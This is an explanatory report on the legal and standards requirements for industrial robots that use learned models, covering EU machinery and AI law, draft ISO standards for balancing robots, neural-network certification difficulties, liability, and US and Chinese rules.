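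Dexmate, a company in California, avoids the problem by putting its robot's arms on a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics. The robot's weight sits low and its wheels are far enough apart to keep it upright without power, so an ordinary emergency stop works. Dexmate's co-founder says the robot will not fall. Engineers would still have to check that it stays upright with its arms stretched out, carrying the heaviest load and braking as hard as it can. The robot also can't climb stairs.

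### The standard for balancing robots

Existing standards do not fully cover balancing robots in factories. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots does not cover factories. ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 to fill this gap. It applies to industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power (ISO). A robot on a stable wheeled base would come under another planned standard, ISO 26058-1.

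The scope is limited to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it leaves out homes and restaurants. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator entirely controls, and hazards from loads such as acids and molten metal. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 will cover its integration into a workplace.

More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and aim to publish it around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea (2026). ISO approved the project in May 2025, and the group has met in Boston, Barcelona and Seoul. The US delegation's leadership includes the robot makers Agility and Boston Dynamics, with an Agility employee as project leader (Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025)). These companies know the machines well, but they also have an interest in requirements that their own products can meet.

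The newest version is a committee draft, which ISO registered in May 2026 and sent to the committee for consultation. After the committee agrees on a text, at least 75% of voting ISO members must approve it as a draft international standard, and a final vote may follow (ISO (2026)). The requirements could still change, and the public summary does not explain how a manufacturer would have to prove that its balancing policy is reliable enough.

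## What do law and standards require before such a machine may be used?

Before a robot may be sold in the European Union, or started up in a factory that built it for its own use, the maker must show that it meets legal safety requirements. From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets these requirements, replacing a directive from 2006. The regulation allows learned models in robots, and in most cases the maker can check its own machine. The rules are much stricter when a learned model is used to protect people.

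Machines built for temporary research use in laboratories are exempt. A pilot on a working production line, such as the Siemens packing trial, would probably not be exempt.

### Who has to check the machine

In a conformity assessment, the maker shows that a product meets the legal requirements. For most machines, the maker does this alone. It assesses the risks, documents the design and attaches the CE mark, which declares that the machine complies. For some riskier products, a notified body, which is an independent organisation authorised by a national government, must also examine the design or the maker's quality system. Annex I of the regulation lists these products in two parts.

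A notified body must always assess products in Part A. Two of the six categories in Part A concern machine learning. One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers machinery with a built-in safety system. Both apply to systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". If a robot has such a system built in, the notified body assesses only that system.

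Part B includes chainsaws, some metal presses, devices that detect people, and logic units for safety functions. A maker may assess these products itself, but only if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards written at the request of the European Commission. Without them, the maker needs a notified body here too, as draft minutes from the European Commission (2026) confirm. The Commission told an industry representative that makers would not be exempt if the standards were late, according to its *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025).

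The regulation reserves Part A for products with a serious potential risk and a further problem, such as a lack of standards or uncertainty about how to assess a new technology. The Commission can move a category to the other part as knowledge improves.

### A laser scanner or a camera

Suppose a factory buys two robots that load steel parts into a lathe. Both use a VLA to move the parts. One has a certified laser scanner and a safety controller that cut the power when somebody comes near. The other has no scanner and relies on a neural network to detect people in the camera images and trigger the stop.

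In the robot with the scanner, the VLA performs no safety function, so the robot is not in Annex I and its manufacturer can assess it without a third party. The scanner's manufacturer must follow the rules for Part B.

Self-assessment does not exempt the VLA from the safety requirements. Errors in the control system must not lead to dangerous situations, and the robot must not drop or throw what it is holding. A VLA that drops one part in a hundred can't meet the second requirement by itself, so the maker might add a tray and side panels to keep falling parts away from people's feet. Where current technology can't fully meet a requirement, the European Union still obliges the maker to come as close as possible.

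Autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour must meet extra requirements. They must not act beyond their "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct them at any time. A safety controller can enforce the movement space with position limits, but enforcing the task is harder, because a planner could have the robot put a can of solvent beside a curing oven without leaving its permitted space.

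In the robot with the camera, the network performs a safety function. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) use almost the same example, a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop. Who has to assess the network depends on whether it is "self-evolving" and on how it reaches the market:

| The learned model's job | Place in Annex I | Who assesses it |
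|---|---|---|
| Moves parts behind a separate safety system | None | The maker |
| Detects people and counts as self-evolving | Part A | A notified body |
| Detects people, is not self-evolving, sold as a separate device | Part B | The maker if harmonised standards cover everything, otherwise a notified body |
| Detects people, is not self-evolving, built into the robot | Apparently none | The maker |

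The last row follows from the regulation's definition of a safety component, which covers only products sold independently. A detector that the robot's maker builds in would not be a separate product, and a robot arm is not otherwise listed in Part B. On this reading, a company could use a neural network to control the protective stop and approve it without any outside check.

A humanoid must meet the same general requirements, including being stable enough not to fall over. Its emergency stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". The regulation also permits an operational stop that leaves the motors powered, if the machine monitors the stop. The law could therefore allow a humanoid to keep balancing while stopped, but ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for balancing robots, is still a draft.

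### Does a frozen model evolve?

A developer can freeze a model after training so that its weights do not change in use. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a frozen model belongs in Part A.

The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that the behaviour a model acquires in training is a form of evolution that appears only during operation. On this reading, most machine-learning components in machinery would probably face the stricter rules. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* adds that a model with fixed parameters may count as self-evolving if it was trained to respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells AI assessments, so it would benefit if others accepted this reading.

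The ordinary meaning of "evolve" is to keep changing, which suggests that the term does not cover a person detector that has stopped learning, since it gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image. The regulation also requires makers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour after it reaches the market, which fits a machine that goes on learning.

But the purpose of Part A supports Intertek's reading, because missing standards and uncertain methods are as much of a problem with a frozen network as with one that keeps learning. The regulation also forbids a machine to change its own settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could be dangerous, so few makers could lawfully sell a safety function that keeps learning. If Part A covered only those functions, it would apply to almost no products. Intertek's reading is the safer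 basis for a maker's plans, although a court might reject it.

For a detector sold separately, the dispute currently makes little difference, because a maker without suitable harmonised standards needs a notified body under either part. According to a European Commission record, the representative of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC said in April 2025 that he knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI. He thought this might be partly because few machines seemed to use AI-based safety systems. Harmonised machinery standards for AI were still unavailable in August 2026, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks.

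The dispute matters most for a detector built into a robot, because the outcome determines whether anyone outside the company examines the network. Guidance is starting to appear. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) include a sheet on the two machine-learning categories, and IBF Solutions reports that the first chapters of the Commission's guide to the regulation exist in draft. The guide won't settle the question, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

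### How machinery moved within the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI system in a product is high-risk if product law requires an outside assessment and the system is either a safety component or a regulated product in its own right. The draft guidelines apply this rule to both parts of the machinery list, even where a maker that follows harmonised standards may do the assessment itself.

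A robot with a learned person detector would have had to comply directly with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed that on 27 July 2026. Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Omnibus deleted machinery from Section A and added the Machinery Regulation to Section B as point 21. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by Section A, such as lifts and toys. For products covered by Section B, only the Act's classification rule and a few other articles apply, including one on testing in real-world conditions.

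The duties are meant to return through machinery law. The Omnibus requires the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers that a law gives it. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) lists what these rules must reflect, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. The incident reports could fill part of the gap in the accident records, but only for models that count as high-risk.

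| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus |
| 9 December 2026 | The new Product Liability Directive |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses, such as safety components in water, gas and electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products such as lifts; latest date for the new AI requirements in machinery law |

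The December 2027 date could affect a utility that uses a language model to supervise a plant, if the model serves as a safety component. For about 18 months before the August 2028 date, the Machinery Regulation will apply but may not yet contain the new AI requirements. A learned safety function will still have to meet the regulation's existing requirements. For example, an autonomous machine with self-evolving behaviour must be able to record data about its safety decisions, and its maker must ensure the data remain available for a year.

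During this period, makers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that a high-risk system meets the AI-related requirements. They can do so only once such standards exist, and the delay in producing them was one reason for the Omnibus. A general AI standard would probably still not let the maker of a person detector avoid a notified body, because under Part B the standards must be specific to the type of product and cover all its requirements.

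The Omnibus also narrowed what counts as a safety function under the AI Act. A system now has one only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and automation alone does not qualify. But a component can still count as a safety component if its failure endangers somebody. In draft guidelines, the European Commission gives the example of software that makes a gas boiler more efficient but could cause carbon monoxide to form if it failed. A VLA that could swing a part into a worker might count for the same reason. The VLA in the robot with the scanner would still not be high-risk, because machinery law requires no outside assessment of that robot. The draft guidelines predate the Omnibus, so the final version may differ.

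### Why neural networks fit badly into safety standards

A notified body also needs a method for judging the camera robot's network. The main international document on this is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a January 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI. It gives information rather than requirements, so nobody can certify a product to it.

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how directly they affect a safety function. They range from AI that makes decisions within the safety function, as in the robot with the camera, to AI that has no influence on it. The robot with the scanner falls in between, because its VLA is outside the safety function but could still place greater demands on the scanner, for example by moving the robot quickly towards the aisle more often.

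The report also sorts AI technologies into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. They are not sufficient for Class II, but engineers can identify the additional properties and methods needed. No such methods are known for Class III. A deep network that detects people would normally be in Class II at best.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to turn this approach into requirements, with separate parts for guidance and examples. All three parts were still drafts in 2025. A technical specification carries less weight than a full international standard, and it would not count as a harmonised standard in Europe unless the EU adopted it as one.

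Under conventional safety standards, an engineer is expected to trace each requirement to a part of the design, then to the code and finally to a test. For a light curtain, the requirement "stop when the beam breaks" can be traced to a particular circuit and a few lines of code. A neural network has no single line of code or weight that corresponds to "recognise a person who is crouching behind a pallet", so the developer can trace that requirement to training images of crouching people but not to a specific part of the network.

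Some familiar checks also lose their value when applied to neural networks. Engineers often measure whether their tests have run every line of a program, but processing a single image runs nearly every line of a neural network's program, even if the network fails to detect a person in the image.

A neural network's failure rate is also hard to establish. Relay makers know from experience how often relays wear out. A frozen network does not wear out, but it repeats the same mistake whenever it receives the same image. Its failure rate therefore depends on how often such images occur, which may differ between two factories with identical robots. Showing by direct measurement that the rate is low enough for PL d would take around 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure.

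Safety functions are usually made more dependable by duplication, but duplicating a neural network helps less than duplicating hardware. Suppose two networks each miss one approaching person in 1,000. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same person once in a million approaches. But if the second network misses one in ten of the people the first one misses, perhaps because they learned from similar images, both fail once in 10,000 approaches. A different kind of sensor, such as radar, is more likely to make independent mistakes.

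Updates are also harder to reassess. An engineer who changes one module of a conventional program can keep much of the evidence for the other modules, but retraining can change every weight in a network.

Certification remains possible in principle. A maker could restrict the network to one well-lit cell, add a radar and a monitor for blocked cameras, and claim only what the tests support. But the maker would still have to agree with the notified body on how much evidence is enough, because no harmonised standard specifies the amount.

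### When the factory changes the model

A factory that changes a robot can take on the maker's legal duties. The European Union calls a change a "substantial modification" if the original maker did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. These include a new guard or protective device that forces a change to the existing safety control system.

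Suppose the factory retrains its VLA to lift heavier parts and swing them over the aisle. If the factory must then add another scanner and alter the safety controller, it has probably made a substantial modification and must have the changed machine assessed. If retraining only made the robot drop more parts, it would probably not count as a substantial modification, even though some of the original test results would no longer apply. An update that the maker planned from the start is also not a substantial modification, so the original assessment has to cover it.

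The robot must also identify the software it needs to operate safely and keep evidence of changes to that software. Records of new versions of safety software must stay available for five years. These rules would help an investigator find out which detector the camera robot was running, but they don't clearly cover a VLA that performs no safety function.

### Who pays after an accident

A maker that complies with the Machinery Regulation can still face claims. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

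Proving a defect in a VLA could be very hard because even its developer may be unable to explain why the arm moved as it did. The directive therefore allows a court to order the maker to disclose evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If the maker doesn't disclose it, the court presumes the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. A court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

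The maker remains liable for defects caused by software updates under its control, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. This gives makers a reason to monitor their models after sale. Workers may claim under the directive for injuries, but it does not cover damage to property used only for work, such as a factory's lathe.

Claimants generally have three years to sue from the time they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but the Machinery Regulation requires makers to keep data on safety decisions for only one year. A maker that deletes the data after a year may have no records to show the court if it is sued later.

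The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and to take account of the state of science and technology to reduce their liability risk. For a vision-language-action (VLA) model, this presumably includes published results such as the violent contacts that occurred when a wrist camera froze.

### The United States and China

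In the United States, responsibility falls mainly on the employer. OSHA has no standard for robots, but its rules on machine guarding and lockout apply, and the general duty clause requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. No federal body has to approve an industrial robot before sale, so a factory could install the camera robot without an outside assessment.

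The US robot safety standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, adopts the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, including its protective modes for robots that share a space with people. Compliance is voluntary, but customers can require it in their contracts, and OSHA can use such a standard after an accident as evidence that the industry recognised a hazard. The standard gives no method for proving that a neural network detects people reliably enough.

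China has concentrated on humanoids. It introduced a standards system for them in 2026, and its measures also include robot registration and a proposed mandatory ethics standard. The system is a plan for a family of standards, so it doesn't show that any particular robot is safe. Most Chinese national standards are recommendations, but companies may not make, sell or import products that violate a mandatory one. If the government adopts the ethics standard, it could therefore have a much stronger effect than the rest of the system.

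Registration could help investigators identify a robot after an accident, but they would still need to know which version of the policy it was running.

### One assessment or two

Machinery makers objected to applying the AI Act on top of the Machinery Regulation because they would have had to prove the safety of the same function under two laws. In April 2025, Ireland asked whether a machine might need one notified body for machinery and another for AI, and the Commission could not yet give a definite answer. This uncertainty would make it hard for a small company to plan a product, and two assessors could reach different conclusions about the same component, such as a camera.

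Lawmakers largely accepted this argument in the Omnibus. EUROGIP expects that makers will in principle need only one assessment, but notes that the actual effect depends on what the delegated acts contain. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, the machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

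Removing a second law is different from removing the outside assessor. A company that wants to bring a robot to market quickly has a reason to interpret unclear test results favourably, and its customers can't check the network by looking at it. Most companies also publish too little about their tests for anyone else to judge them. These are good reasons to require an outside assessment of the camera robot, whether or not its network counts as self-evolving.

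An outside assessor can't make up for missing evidence. In 2025, notified bodies had only a working group on AI-powered safety features, so they had little shared experience. Without an agreed method, one body may accept a test that another would reject, and makers could choose the more lenient body. Frequent assessments could also discourage makers from releasing updates that would make a robot safer.

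The requirement also covers only models that perform safety functions, so it would not address dangers such as the planner that leaves solvent beside an oven.

Even without measuring a failure rate of one in a million hours, an assessor can check that the test images were not also in the training data, that the tests included people who were kneeling or partly hidden, and that the maker retests the network after every update. If the evidence for the camera is still too weak, the assessor can refuse the certificate, and the maker can fit a laser scanner.
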